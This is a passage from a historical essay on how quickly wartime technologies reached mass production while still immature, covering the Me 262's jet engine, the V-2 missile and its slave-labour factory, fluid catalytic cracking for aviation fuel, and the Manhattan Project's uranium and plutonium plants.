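The Me 262's performance is the best evidence that it was more than a cheap substitute. It was about 70 mph faster than the best conventional Allied fighters and 100 mph faster than the Welland-powered Meteor. The Luftwaffe was losing control of the air over Germany and had good reason to want that speed, whatever the engine cost. The Welland, however, weighed about half as much as the Me 262's Jumo engine for four fifths of the thrust, and burned roughly a quarter less fuel per pound of thrust.

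The dates count against Giffard's strongest claim, that Germany designed the engine for production under concentration-camp conditions. Franz's team started on the 004B in 1940, and production did not move into the tunnels until 1944. The team designed the engine to use less scarce metal and to be easy to make, and the regime later found that such an engine suited forced labour. Budrass replies that output would collapse unless production workers had a minimum of food and safety. Giffard is right that Budrass's supporting study proves little about the Jumo, because it covers two companies that did not make jets.

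Her case is stronger on the timing. Milch ordered mass production just before the blades began to fail, and full production started within months of the repair. Germany chose the jet for its speed and could make thousands because it was cheap and simple, but put the engine into service before it was reliable.

### What Germany gained from a short-lived engine

Germany built almost nine times as many turbojets as Britain. If every German engine ran for 25 hours before its first overhaul and every British engine for 150, the German engines would have run for about 162,000 hours in total, less than one and a half times the British total of about 112,000. If a third of the German engines never entered service, the German total would fall to about 108,000 hours, slightly below the British one.

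This calculation is rough because BMW's engines and the later British models had different service lives, and both countries could overhaul and reuse engines. It also treats an hour of engine use in 1944 as equal to one in 1946. Germany needed fast aircraft at once, while Britain could rely on its piston-engined fighters in the meantime and by 1945 had more and better jet engine designs ready for production. Engines that lasted 25 hours were a reasonable choice for a country that expected to lose its aircraft within weeks, but almost any other user would have used most of the extra output to replace worn-out engines.

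## The V-2 rocket in serial production while its design kept changing

Unlike a worn Jumo engine, which mechanics could overhaul and run again, a V-2 flew only once, and any serious fault in flight meant the army lost the missile. Germany still began series production most of a year before engineers fixed the most common fault, and it built more than 6,000 V-2s.

The V-2, which the German army called the A4, burned alcohol and liquid oxygen for about a minute and then coasted along a high arc like an artillery shell. It carried a one-tonne warhead about 200 miles. Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer who ran the army's rocket programme, set its size and range in March 1936. Wernher von Braun led the engineers who developed it at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast.

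### From the first long flight to 690 missiles a month

The first two V-2 launches, in June and August 1942, failed. The third, on 3 October, covered 190 kilometres. Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* reports that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, told Dornberger on 22 December that Hitler had approved production. The output figures below are for the underground Mittelwerk factory and come from *German V-Weapon*, an online table of monthly production.

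| Milestone | V-2 | Months from decision |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | October 1942, flight of 190 km | −2 |
| Production decision | December 1942, Hitler's order | 0 |
| First production unit | 31 December 1943, first Mittelwerk missiles | 12 |
| First sustained volume | September 1944, 629 missiles | 21 |
| Peak output | January 1945, 690 missiles | 25 |

The army ordered a production plant at Peenemünde in November 1938, and the V-2 reached volume production 70 months later. The 1942 date fits the definition of a production decision better, because Hitler had withheld the order for mass production until the missile was proven. Counting from that date, the V-2 took 21 months, slightly less than the B-17's 24.

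Monthly output rose from 50 in January 1944 to 437 in May, doubling about every five and a half weeks, and then fell to 86 in July. Technical faults caused part of the fall. Hitler had also cut missile production that spring because he preferred the V-1 flying bomb, and the Mittelwerk had to confine missile assembly to the southern half of its tunnels to make room for Junkers engines. Output recovered to 629 within two months, so the factory had probably kept most of its capacity. Production then levelled off between 600 and 700 a month, short of the planned 900.

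The Mittelwerk made 5,917 missiles in all, about half the 12,000 in its contract. Peenemünde made between 250 and 505 more, depending on the source.

### The prisoners who built the factory and the missiles

Concentration camp prisoners dug out the Mittelwerk's tunnels and did most of the V-2 assembly. The SS brought the first 107 from Buchenwald on 28 August 1943. Prisoners blasted rock, dragged in machinery by hand, and slept in the tunnels amid the dust and noise. By the end of the winter, 3,000 had died and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, according to Neufeld's *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*. About 17,500 had arrived by then, so roughly a third had died or been sent away.

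About 60,000 people passed through the Mittelbau camps, which supplied the Mittelwerk and other underground projects nearby. Between 20,000 and 25,000 died. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2 and most of the rest to tunnelling for aircraft factories. V-2 attacks killed a little over 5,000 people, so at least twice as many died making the missile. Deaths at other V-2 sites could raise the production toll by as many as 10,000.

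The rocket engineers helped choose to use slave labour. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005) treats it as the specialists' own decision, and the dates support that view. In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, Peenemünde's chief production engineer, toured an aircraft works that used camp prisoners and came back enthusiastic. In June, two months before an air raid drove production underground, Peenemünde asked the SS for 1,400 prisoners.

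The Mittelwerk produced its first missiles four months after the first prisoners arrived. Its managers achieved that speed by working people to death, so the four months are useless as a measure of how quickly a factory can be fitted out.

### What did not yet work

In 1936 Dornberger specified an engine with 55,000 pounds of thrust, when the largest his team had built produced 3,300. The engineers eventually reached that thrust with eighteen small injectors, which sprayed the propellants into the combustion chamber. A single large injector would have been simpler, but they had no time to perfect one, so the stopgap went into production.

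A turbopump forced the alcohol and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber at high pressure. Grigorieff, in *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora*, explains that pumps, combustion chambers and many valves were not fully interchangeable, so workers had to match a set for each missile. Technicians also had to test-fire every engine before final assembly, and one of the test sites was at Lehesten, 128 kilometres from the Mittelwerk. Ford had spent many months on dies for the B-24 to avoid fitting parts individually.

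Guidance was the V-2's least mature part. The missile's range depended on its speed when the engine stopped, which the controls had to measure to one part in a thousand. In 1936 the team did not know what an accelerometer, the instrument needed for this measurement, looked like. A British report of June 1943, published by German History in Documents and Images as *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets*, identified control in flight as the main problem. It predicted that an early V-2 would be so erratic that London would be its only worthwhile target.

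The prediction was largely right. Dornberger had wanted an error of at most 0.3 per cent of the range, or about half a mile. In *The German V-2*, he reports that 74 per cent of the missiles launched landed within an 18-mile target circle, and he blames drifting gyroscopes that his team could not improve in time for the inaccuracy. Planners in 1940 had intended the missile for warehouses, airfields and railway yards, but the army ended up with one that could be aimed only at a city.

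### Why missiles broke up above the target

Until August 1943, the engineers at Peenemünde fired their missiles only over the sea. Each missile carried bags of dye. Trackers assumed the coloured patch on the water marked where the complete missile had landed, but the dye could not show whether it was still intact on impact.

After the raid on Peenemünde, the army moved its test launches to Poland, where the missiles came down on land. Crews fired up to ten a day that winter, both to train and to test the first production models. According to Dornberger, 10 per cent lost thrust and fell back on the launch site, 20 per cent exploded on the way up, 40 per cent flew the whole course but blew apart two or three miles above the ground, and the remaining 30 per cent reached the ground intact.

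The engineers needed most of 1944 to explain the failures. Equipment for radioing measurements from the missile to the ground became available only at the end of 1943, covered only a few points, and usually showed what had happened after the first part failed. The engineers found that vibration was making an electrical relay drop out and loosening fittings in the propellant pipes. The third fault was in the skin near the nose. Friction with the air heated it to about 600°C during re-entry. The weakened metal fluttered and burst, and air rushed in and tore the missile apart.

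The repair was a cuff riveted around the weak section. Dornberger says it helped noticeably but gives no new failure rate. It came in late 1944 at the earliest, after the army had begun firing at Paris on 6 September and at London two days later. Until then, the danger of a mid-air break-up also made the missiles that did arrive less destructive. The army fitted an insensitive fuse because a sensitive one might have gone off too early, and as a result the missile often buried itself before exploding.

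During this invention delay, the engineers spent more than a year after the first long flight unaware that they had a problem, then most of another year solving it. Test firings over land in early 1943 could have revealed the problem sooner, though they would have reduced secrecy and endangered the people below. An Allied raid meant to stop the V-2 eventually forced the Germans into the tests that revealed its worst fault.

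### Where the figure of 65,000 changes comes from

Popular histories often say the V-2 went through about 65,000 design changes. The closest firm statement comes from Dornberger, who told a meeting of historians of technology in December 1962 that the team had released about 60,000 changes between the time it thought it could freeze the design for mass production and the end of the war. He cited a 1951 article by von Braun. The 65,000 figure probably also comes from these two men, who had run the programme and liked to stress how hard it had been.

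The number counts changes the engineers released, not faults or redesigned parts, and a single new pipe fitting could require changes to several drawings. Dornberger complained that his engineers kept having new ideas and wanted production to wait for them, so many of the changes were probably improvements the missile didn't need. If the count starts with the production order of December 1942, it averages more than 2,000 changes a month, or ten for every missile the Mittelwerk made.

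Some of the trouble arose because Peenemünde had often built its test missiles with custom-made equipment. In April 1944, with the Mittelwerk already turning out 253 missiles a month, von Braun was still discussing with Albin Sawatzki, who directed production there, how to convert that equipment into assemblies that a factory could easily make and install. The drawings therefore kept changing well into the ramp, and prisoners who knew German repeatedly updated them. Parts came from suppliers all over Germany and often did not fit, so other prisoners filed or remachined them. The first missiles, finished on New Year's Eve 1943, had so many defects that they went back to the factory almost at once.

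Modification centres, which handled many late changes to American aircraft, would have been little help with the V-2, because its worst faults were in its skin, pipes and wiring. Correcting these meant altering the missile on the assembly line or taking a finished one apart.

### Priorities, the raid and the move underground

Dornberger claimed that the V-2 came at least two years too late because Hitler had withheld support until July 1943, partly due to a dream that no such missile would ever reach England.

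Neufeld checked this story against the army's files, and most of it did not match. Hitler did cut Peenemünde's steel quota from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000 in November 1939, and the programme briefly dropped to third priority in September 1940. But Hitler called the missile revolutionary when he met Dornberger in August 1941, according to Dornberger's own notes. Dornberger left the meeting out of his memoirs. The guidance department reported that it had met nearly all its goals for 1940, the worst year for priorities. Neufeld concludes that the priority disputes delayed development by a few months, and that perhaps a few more were lost because so many other weapons also had top priority.

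The shortage of steel and builders mainly delayed the production plant, which did not delay the missile. The plant's assembly line was almost ready in August 1943, when the V-2's worst tests were still to come. Finishing the plant earlier would have produced defective missiles sooner. Dornberger's claim of a two-year delay is also hard to reconcile with the flight record, since the V-2 had not yet flown successfully two years before September 1944.

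On the night of 17 August 1943 about 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde. They killed 735 people, most of them foreign construction workers in a nearby camp, but missed the wind tunnel and the main test stands. Dornberger says the site was working full time again after four weeks. Moving production to the Mittelwerk took longer and, together with technical problems, set the schedule back by several months. Production in those months would have yielded few usable missiles anyway, because nobody yet knew why they were breaking up.

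Supply problems caused further delay. Purchasing was one of the hardest parts of setting up the Mittelwerk, bombing disrupted its suppliers, and the army was short of the vehicles and equipment it needed for launches. The missile also required large amounts of liquid oxygen, so planners added production capacity. Propellants do not seem to have limited the attacks much by the winter of 1944–45, when crews were launching about 140 missiles a week, or some 600 a month, and the Mittelwerk was making about 650 a month.

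### The V-1, a simpler new weapon

The Luftwaffe began developing its own long-range weapon, the V-1, in the spring of 1942. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft, and its technology was also new, because nobody had mass-produced its type of crude jet engine. It nevertheless reached volume production only about two years after the project began, compared with eight and a half years from Dornberger's specification for the V-2.

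*German V-Weapon* lists 76 V-1s for February 1944, 2,500 for May, a peak of 3,419 in September, and 30,257 in total. It describes these figures as unverified, but V-1 production would still be well ahead of V-2 production even if the error were large. V-1 output doubled five times in the three months from February to May, while V-2 output doubled three times in its first four months.

Simplicity also made testing cheaper. According to the same page, testing and development used up 6,000 to 8,000 V-1s, at least a fifth of all those made. Dornberger's programme used 580 V-2s for development and training. By his figure, each V-2 cost about $38,000, a price that fell as output grew, and no army could afford to fire thousands of them to find faults. Neither missile was a precision weapon, however, and fighters and anti-aircraft guns could shoot down the V-1, while nothing could stop a V-2 in flight.

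### Volume before reliability

The V-2 reached volume production about as quickly as an established bomber, but a much smaller share of its output was usable. Grigorieff counts 4,575 missiles made for the firing batteries between August 1944 and March 1945. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen* says that 2,639 hit England or the Continent, while Dornberger's figures total 3,165, so between 58 and 69 per cent of the missiles came down in enemy territory, often miles from the target. The museum adds that malfunctions kept about 15 per cent on the ground.

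Some early production was necessary because engineers had to fire many missiles to study the break-ups, and Peenemünde's workshops were making no more than 30 a month. But the Mittelwerk had built 1,588 by the end of August 1944, almost three times as many as the whole programme used for tests and training. A few hundred would have supplied the launches in Poland. The Mittelwerk used skilled workers and scarce parts to build the other thousand or so while the missile still had a known fault.

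The US Army took a similar risk by producing the B-29 before its design was settled, but it recovered because mechanics in Kansas could repair the aircraft that came off the line unfit to fly. A V-2 that failed destroyed itself and most of the evidence of what had gone wrong. Starting production early is therefore much riskier for a product that can be used only once.

Neufeld goes further in an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), arguing that the V-2 came too early to be an effective weapon and that Germany should have put the money into conventional aircraft. Better guidance and a sound fuselage would not have made much difference, since each missile delivered only a one-tonne warhead.

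## Fluid catalytic cracking and the expansion of 100-octane aviation fuel

Like the builders of the V-2, the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey committed to production before its technology fully worked. In May 1940 its board funded a full-size refinery unit, although the catalyst did not yet circulate properly. Its engineers solved the problem in a small pilot plant within three months, before construction of the full-size unit began. By the end of the war, American refiners had 34 of these units, called fluid catalytic crackers. They made the same fuel as older equipment, so the new process can be compared with proven ones within the same industry.

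### Why engines needed 100-octane fuel

A piston engine compresses fuel and air before a spark lights them. Compressing the mixture more gives more power, but beyond a certain point some of it explodes on its own. This explosion, called knock, can wreck an aircraft engine. Octane rating measures how well a fuel resists knock. Iso-octane, a hydrocarbon that burns smoothly, scores 100, and heptane, which knocks readily, scores 0. An 87-octane fuel knocks like a mixture of 87 per cent iso-octane and 13 per cent heptane.

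According to the War Production Board, 87 octane was the best fuel available a few years before the war. The Army's experimental B-15 bomber was slow mainly because nobody made powerful enough engines, which would have needed better fuel. Time's *Gas and Supergas* put the gain in power per gallon from 100-octane fuel at 20 per cent. The fuel cost $10 a gallon when chemists first made it in flasks in 1931, and 15 cents at the refinery by the time of the article.

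Crude oil contains few hydrocarbons that resist knock well enough for 100-octane fuel, so refiners blended the fuel from several ingredients. *Petroleum-Refining Methods Available For Wartime Demands* (Thornton and Dickerman, 1942) lists base stock, alkylate and isopentane. Base stock was a good ordinary gasoline. Alkylate was a synthetic liquid rich in hydrocarbons like iso-octane. Refiners made it by using strong acid to join isobutane to butylenes, which are gases given off in cracking. Isopentane evaporates easily and helps an engine start. A little tetraethyl lead raised the octane rating further. Alkylate was scarce, but a better base stock needed less of it, so refiners could make more aviation fuel from the same supply.

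### Three ways to crack oil over a catalyst

Cracking breaks the large molecules of heavy oil into smaller ones suitable for gasoline. Until 1936 refiners relied mainly on heat and pressure. A catalyst of clay or a similar material made better gasoline, but carbon coated the catalyst within minutes and had to be burned off with air. The three processes differed in how they alternated between cracking the oil and burning off the carbon.

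The French engineer Eugène Houdry left the catalyst in place and switched each vessel between oil vapour and air. The first commercial unit started at Paulsboro, New Jersey, in April 1936, with workers turning the valves by hand (Avidan, Edwards and Owen, 1990, *INNOVATIVE IMPROVEMENTS HIGHLIGHT FCC'S PAST AND FUTURE*). In the Thermofor process, catalyst beads sank through a reactor and then a kiln, and a bucket elevator lifted them back to the top. In the fluid process, gas carried a fine catalyst powder between the two vessels.

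| Process | State in 1940 | First full-size unit | Capacity, barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdry fixed bed | 14 plants | 1936 | 140,000 in 1940 |
| Thermofor moving bed | In development | 1943 | Nearly 300,000 by the end of the war |
| Fluid bed | Pilot plant | May 1942 | Over 500,000 by the end of the war |

Jersey's motive was at first commercial. In October 1938 it formed a group with other oil and engineering companies to find a process outside Houdry's patents. Houdry's licence cost $125 per barrel of daily capacity, a large sum compared with the $179 per barrel that the first fluid units later cost to build on site. Avidan and colleagues think the fee was similar to those for other cracking processes, and that dislike between Houdry and Jersey's executives may also have motivated Jersey.

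### From a screw pump to a standpipe

Jersey's pilot plant at Baton Rouge, Louisiana, could process 100 barrels a day. From December 1939 it cracked oil in 450 feet of coiled pipe, while a mechanical screw circulated the powdered catalyst. The yields were as expected, but the catalyst clumped and lost activity in the screw, according to *FLUID CATALYTIC CRACKING HITS 50 YEAR MARK ON THE RUN* (Reichle, 1992).

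The solution came from passing gas through fine powder, which separates the grains slightly and makes the powder flow like a liquid. Jersey had been studying this behavior with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. A tall column of the powder also exerts pressure at its base, as water does. On 24 May 1940 Jersey finished a 120-foot vertical pipe, or standpipe, to test this. The flowing powder weighed 26 pounds per cubic foot, so a full column should have produced about 22 pounds per square inch (120 × 26 ÷ 144), and the engineers measured 20.

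That pressure could replace the screw. Used catalyst flowed down one standpipe, through a valve and into a stream of air, which carried it up to the regenerator and burned off the carbon. Clean catalyst flowed down another standpipe into hot oil vapour, which carried it to the reactor. Both vessels could therefore run continuously.

Jersey shut the pilot plant on 19 June to rebuild it, and the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg had a new design three days later. The engineers replaced one type of valve with another before oil went in on 4 August. The plant then ran almost continuously until June 1941.

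The board had approved the full-size unit on 9 May 1940, and construction began on 16 September. Invention therefore delayed construction by at most about four months after the production decision, and probably by less, because the designers needed some of that time anyway. Most of the invention came earlier, as Jersey had worked on catalytic cracking since 1936. The process took 5 million hours of research, development and engineering in all, 40 times the 125,000 hours of engineering specific to the Baton Rouge unit.

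### The first unit at Baton Rouge

The unit stood 19 storeys high and contained 6,000 tons of steel and 85 miles of pipe. Construction took just over 19 months. Meanwhile the pilot plant kept running, and its results went straight into the design.

By mid-1941 the engineers knew of a better arrangement, in which the catalyst left from the bottom of each vessel instead of blowing out of the top with the gas. Jersey nevertheless froze the design, as Boeing did with the B-17, and built its first three units, at Baton Rouge, Bayway and Baytown, with the old arrangement. Later units used the new one.

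| Milestone | Fluid catalytic cracking | Months from decision |
|---|---|---|
| Production decision | May 1940, Jersey's board approves a full-size unit | 0 |
| First demonstration | August 1940, pilot plant cracks oil using standpipes | 3 |
| First production unit | May 1942, Baton Rouge | 24 |
| First sustained volume | August 1942, start of a 154-day run on aviation fuel | 27 |
| Peak output | By August 1945, 34 units | 63 |

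The decision came before the demonstration, as it did with the B-29. The plant first ran in December 1939, before the decision, but that run is not counted here as the demonstration because the screw-pump version was not fit to build at full size.

The Baton Rouge unit took in its first oil on 25 May 1942 and within ten days was processing 16,600 barrels a day, 28 per cent above its design rate. It made motor gasoline at first. Jersey then changed the catalyst and the way the oil entered, and the unit began making aviation base stock in August. A broken valve stem ended that run after five months.

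In June 1942, when the first unit had run for less than two weeks, refiners were already building about 30 more at a cost of over $100 million. Most of the wartime programme was under way before anyone knew whether a full-size unit would work. Ten months of cracking real oil in the pilot plant had lowered the risk of this large-scale concurrency, and the full-size yields matched the pilot plant's results. Refiners could also shut down and repair a faulty refinery, which was not possible with a V-2.

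### American output by year

The official history of the Petroleum Administration for War, the agency that oversaw the oil industry, gives several of the figures below. The U.S. Supreme Court *Joint Appendix* (2025) reprints part of this history because oil companies cited it in a lawsuit over wartime drilling in Louisiana.

| Date | 100-octane output, barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 40,000 |
| December 1941 | 46,000 |
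| December 1942 | 118,000 |
| 1943, average | About 180,000 |
| May 1944 | About 400,000 |
| 1945, peak | 514,000 |

The May 1944 figure comes from Reid, writing in the trade press. The 1943 average is an estimate based on the War Production Board's report that output was 80.6 million barrels higher in 1944 than in 1943. If output averaged 400,000 barrels a day in 1944, it averaged about 180,000 in 1943. The board also wrote that output had more than doubled each year since 1941, which is consistent with this estimate. But the board's account conflicts with the forecast of 196 million barrels for 1944 that Time printed that summer, because if output more than doubled by growing 80.6 million barrels, the 1944 total was below 162 million. The forecast may have been too optimistic, or may have included fuel from refineries abroad.

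The figure for peak output is better supported. The National Petroleum Council's *Military Aircraft Fuels Productive Capacity* (1947) calculated that in early 1945 refiners could have made about 255,000 barrels a day of a grade higher than 100-octane, which it put at about half their actual 100-octane output at the time.

Aviation fuel output doubled about every nine months during 1942, and about every ten months from then until May 1944. Penicillin output doubled in six weeks at its fastest, but from almost nothing. Aviation fuel production was already 13 million barrels a year in 1941, and increasing it required more large steel refinery equipment. Growth did not visibly speed up when the fluid units arrived, though it would probably have slowed without them.

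### How much of the fuel came from the new process

Fluid catalytic cracking contributed very little to the growth in 100-octane output in 1942. Output rose by 72,000 barrels a day between December 1941 and December 1942, and Baton Rouge was the only fluid unit making aviation fuel for most of the second half of the year. When it ran for aviation fuel, about 26 per cent of the oil fed to it became base stock. Even at its highest feed rate that year, 18,500 barrels a day, it would have made fewer than 5,000 barrels of base stock a day, or about 7 per cent of the increase. Its butylenes would have added some alkylate. Roughly nine tenths of the first year's growth therefore came from proven processes and from better use of what refineries already had.

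Much of that better use depended on moving components between refineries and covering the losses this caused. One refinery might have spare base stock and another spare alkylate, but shipping either could cost more than the fuel was worth. From July 1942 a government company, the Defense Supplies Corporation, repaid refiners for such losses, so that components could go wherever they would yield the most 100-octane. The company had been set up in 1940 to sign fuel contracts of up to three years, because the Army and Navy could sign for only one year and refiners would not expand on one-year contracts. In 1941 only 15 of the country's 435 refineries made aviation fuel, according to Time's *100% Boost in 100 Octane*. By mid-1944 Time counted 450 plants producing 100-octane, probably including many that supplied only components.

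Refiners also changed their blends as the supply of chemicals changed. Toluene improved the fuel but was needed for TNT, so when the explosives programme grew in late 1944, refiners had to rely more on cumene, made from benzene. It is hard to say how many barrels blending alone added, since many of the components came from new plants.

The fluid process mattered much more by 1945. If all 34 fluid units had matched Baton Rouge's yield, 500,000 barrels of oil a day would have given about 130,000 barrels of base stock, a quarter of peak 100-octane output. Including the alkylate made from the units' butylenes, the share might be a third. At the same yield, the Thermofor units would have given about 77,000 barrels and Houdry's 36,000. The remaining half or so of the fuel was alkylate, isopentane and base stock from other sources. These figures are rough because not every unit ran for aviation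 fuel all the time, and the Houdry figure uses 1940 capacity.

A quarter or a third is probably too high an estimate of the fuel the Allies would have lost without the fluid process, because refiners could have built more Thermofor units instead. Avidan and colleagues judge that the two processes had similar yields and operating costs under the mild conditions of the 1940s, although the first large Thermofor unit started a year after the fluid unit at Baton Rouge. The fluid process gained a clear advantage only after the war, when refiners wanted bigger units and heavier feeds.

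### Steel, compressors and novelty

The war prevented the cleanest comparison, between a fluid unit and a Houdry unit ordered on the same day. Houdry's units used turbo-compressors from Switzerland, which were unavailable by 1942, so refiners could not build the best-understood design. Avidan and colleagues count 14 Houdry plants in 1940, and the encyclopedia entry *Houdry, Eugène Jules* lists 14 units in 1942, which suggests that the proven process had largely stopped expanding.

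Reporting in Time allows a weaker comparison with conventional plants. When the industry agreed in the second half of 1941 to double its capacity, the magazine reported that a new cracking plant could not start producing before August 1942. That implies conventional equipment would take about a year to build, compared with 19 months at Baton Rouge. Novelty may explain some of the difference, but August 1942 was the earliest possible date, and the magazine warned that steel and machinery were already hard to get.

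Later fluid units are more informative, because by then the process was known to work. Designers were working on the improved type in May 1941, and the first one started at Baton Rouge 25 months later, on 25 June 1943. The original unit had taken 24 months from the board's decision. If invention had been the main source of delay, the later unit should have been quicker. Its partly new design may have added some time, but the pilot plant had begun testing the new arrangement in September 1941. The later unit probably took longer because of the wait for materials and equipment, for which refineries competed with shipyards, munitions plants and the synthetic rubber programme. The under secretary of war complained in Time that the rubber programme's priority had left training aircraft without fuel.

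By late 1943 new construction had become too slow to help. Miller (1945), in *Review of Refinery Engineering for 1943*, dates the last two or three 100-octane units authorised before 1944 to January 1945, at least a year after approval. So refiners tried to get more from their existing plant. Output kept rising, but by the end of 1944 the air forces wanted more fuel than the refineries could make.

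## Uranium and plutonium plants of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had much less evidence to support its full-size plants than refiners had for their fluid crackers, most of which they ordered after ten months of trials in a pilot plant. When Roosevelt approved the project's plants on 28 December 1942, the first nuclear reactor was 26 days old, chemists had isolated plutonium only in microscopic amounts, and the favoured method of enriching uranium had not yet produced a sample. By the end of July 1945 the plants had nevertheless made enough material for the test explosion in New Mexico and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

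### Why bomb material needed factories

An atomic bomb needs atoms that split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which split further atoms. Uranium-235 can sustain this chain reaction, but it makes up only about one in 140 uranium atoms. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot sustain one. The two isotopes (varieties of the same element) are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1 per cent, so engineers had to find physical ways to separate them. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

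Plutonium offered a way to avoid this problem. In a reactor, some uranium-238 atoms absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two with chemical reactions, although they must work by remote control because of the radiation.

The uranium plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. At Y-12, magnets bent beams of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curved more sharply into a separate collector. K-25 pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed slightly more easily. S-50 held a liquid uranium compound between hot and cold pipes, where the lighter isotope drifted towards the hot wall and rose. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington.

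In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which method would work first. They had plenty of money and feared that Germany was ahead, so they recommended taking four methods towards full production at once. These included the centrifuge, which the project dropped that November because test machines kept breaking.

Parallel routes protect a project against failure if they fail for different reasons. If three routes each had an even chance of success and failed independently, at least one would succeed with a probability of seven in eight. The Manhattan Project's routes were not fully independent, because they needed the same skilled workers, electrical equipment and metals.

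### Milestones, workforce and cost

In this table, volume means enough material for one weapon. The three uranium plants share a date because they ended up working in series. Numbers in brackets are months from the production decision.

| Milestone | Y-12 | K-25 | S-50 | Hanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | By March 1942, tiny samples at Berkeley (−9) | None before the decision | By January 1943, Navy test columns (−17) | December 1942, Chicago reactor (0) |
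| Production decision | December 1942 (0) | December 1942 (0) | June 1944 (0) | December 1942 (0) |
| First production unit | By February 1944, first 200 grams (14) | February 1945 (26) | Autumn 1944, first racks (3–5) | February 1945, first plutonium reaches Los Alamos (26) |
| First sustained volume | July 1945 (31) | July 1945 (31) | July 1945 (13) | By July 1945 (31) |
| Peak output | After July 1945 | After the war | Mid-1945 | After the war |

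The Manhattan Project took 31 months to produce enough material for one bomb, while Ford's Willow Run plant took 36 months to reach one bomber an hour. The two times are only loosely comparable, because making enough material for one bomb is much easier than producing aircraft at a steady rate.

| Plant | From start of building to first operation | Peak workforce | Cost to end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
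| Y-12 | 8–9 months, first racetrack | Almost 12,000 building, almost 22,000 operating | $478 million |
| K-25 | 17 months, process buildings | Over 25,000 building, 12,000 operating | $512 million |
| S-50 | 69 days | — | $16 million |
| Hanford | 11–16 months, B Reactor | Over 45,000 | $390 million |

The four plants together cost about $1.4 billion, almost fifty times as much as the wartime penicillin plants. Y-12 was cheaper to build than K-25 but needed far more operators. According to the Department of Energy, Y-12 cost $303 million to build and $237 million to operate through 1946. Adding almost $20 million for research brings the sum to about $560 million, although the department gives a total of almost $573 million.

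Estimates of how long the B Reactor, Hanford's first, took to build depend on the starting date. Gerber (1995) counts 11 months from October 1943, while the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* says construction started on 7 June 1943. Gosling writes that workers broke ground for the cooling-water plant on 27 August. These dates probably refer to different parts of the site.

### Rust in the Y-12 magnets

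General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, told the Y-12 contractors in January 1943 to have the first racetrack working by 1 July. A racetrack was an oval of magnets holding 96 vacuum tanks, called calutrons, that separated the uranium isotopes. The plant's size had only just been settled, after a review committee recommended one that would make 100 grams of uranium-235. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Buildings go up at Y-12* describes how James Conant, a senior science administrator, persuaded Groves to change this to 100 grams a day. Builders broke ground on 18 February, a month before the engineers fixed the design.

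A racetrack was 24 times the size of the experimental system at Berkeley, according to Berkeley Lab. The magnets would have needed so much copper that the Army borrowed 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. In late summer a prototype passed its trials after a week of difficulty, and the project went ahead with the full racetrack.

The first racetrack ran badly that autumn. Tanks leaked and shifted under the pull of the magnets, operators made frequent mistakes and, worst of all, the magnet coils shorted out. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)* reports that workers opened some failed coils in early December and found rust and sediment in the cooling oil. Groves inspected them on 15 December and had the magnets sent back to the manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, for cleaning.

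The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944 with precautions against dirty oil. It still broke down often, but by the end of February it had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 per cent. The first four racetracks did not run together until April, four months late. A second stage of smaller racetracks, for raising the enrichment to weapon grade, opened in March, but it separated the isotopes so poorly that its equipment needed a complete redesign.

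The magnet failure came from a small gap in knowledge and had a simple remedy. A longer trial of a full racetrack would probably have exposed the dirty oil, but building a racetrack just for testing could easily have taken more than the four months Y-12 lost.

### A half-mile building without a barrier

The K-25 plant depended on a barrier that nobody could yet make. The barrier had to have millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch and withstand a corrosive uranium gas. The plant needed an enormous quantity of barrier material because each of its 2,892 stages enriched the gas only slightly.

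Early in 1943, researchers at Columbia University, working with Edward Adler and the interior decorator Edward Norris, developed a promising nickel barrier. Groves ordered a factory at Decatur, Illinois, to mass-produce it. In November, Kellex, which was designing the plant that would use the barriers, drew on the same work to develop a better one, according to the Nuclear Museum. The project settled on a barrier in January 1944, but manufacturers did not solve the remaining problems until late that year.

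According to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, Kellex completed a general layout by March 1943 but could not finish the design without barriers and seals. Crews nevertheless began construction on 31 May. They started with the power station, partly because generators took so long to obtain and partly because the government could sell the station to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer, if the process failed. They broke ground for the process buildings in September. The plant was a third complete before Kellex had a suitable barrier.

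A few of K-25's stages were ready for tests in April 1944, but they still lacked acceptable barriers. The plant made its first enriched uranium in February 1945, so the barrier delayed first production by at most ten months after those stages were ready. The delay was probably much shorter, because a few stages would have enriched the gas very little and builders were still working on the others throughout 1944. The barrier had also slowed the design in the spring and summer of 1943, perhaps by a few months.

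### Sealing Hanford's fuel

The Hanford reactors used short cylinders of uranium called slugs. Water cooled the reactors but corroded uranium, so each slug needed a watertight aluminium can. In 1943 the aluminium company Alcoa was the only firm still working on a way to seal the slugs, and many of its cans failed vacuum tests because of faulty welds.

DuPont still did not have enough good slugs in the summer of 1944. The method that eventually worked bonded each slug to its can with molten metal. Workers began loading the B Reactor on 13 September and finished in two weeks. The problem lasted about a year, but it probably delayed the reactor by no more than a few weeks, because most of the search for a solution took place while crews were building it.

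### The reactor that shut itself down

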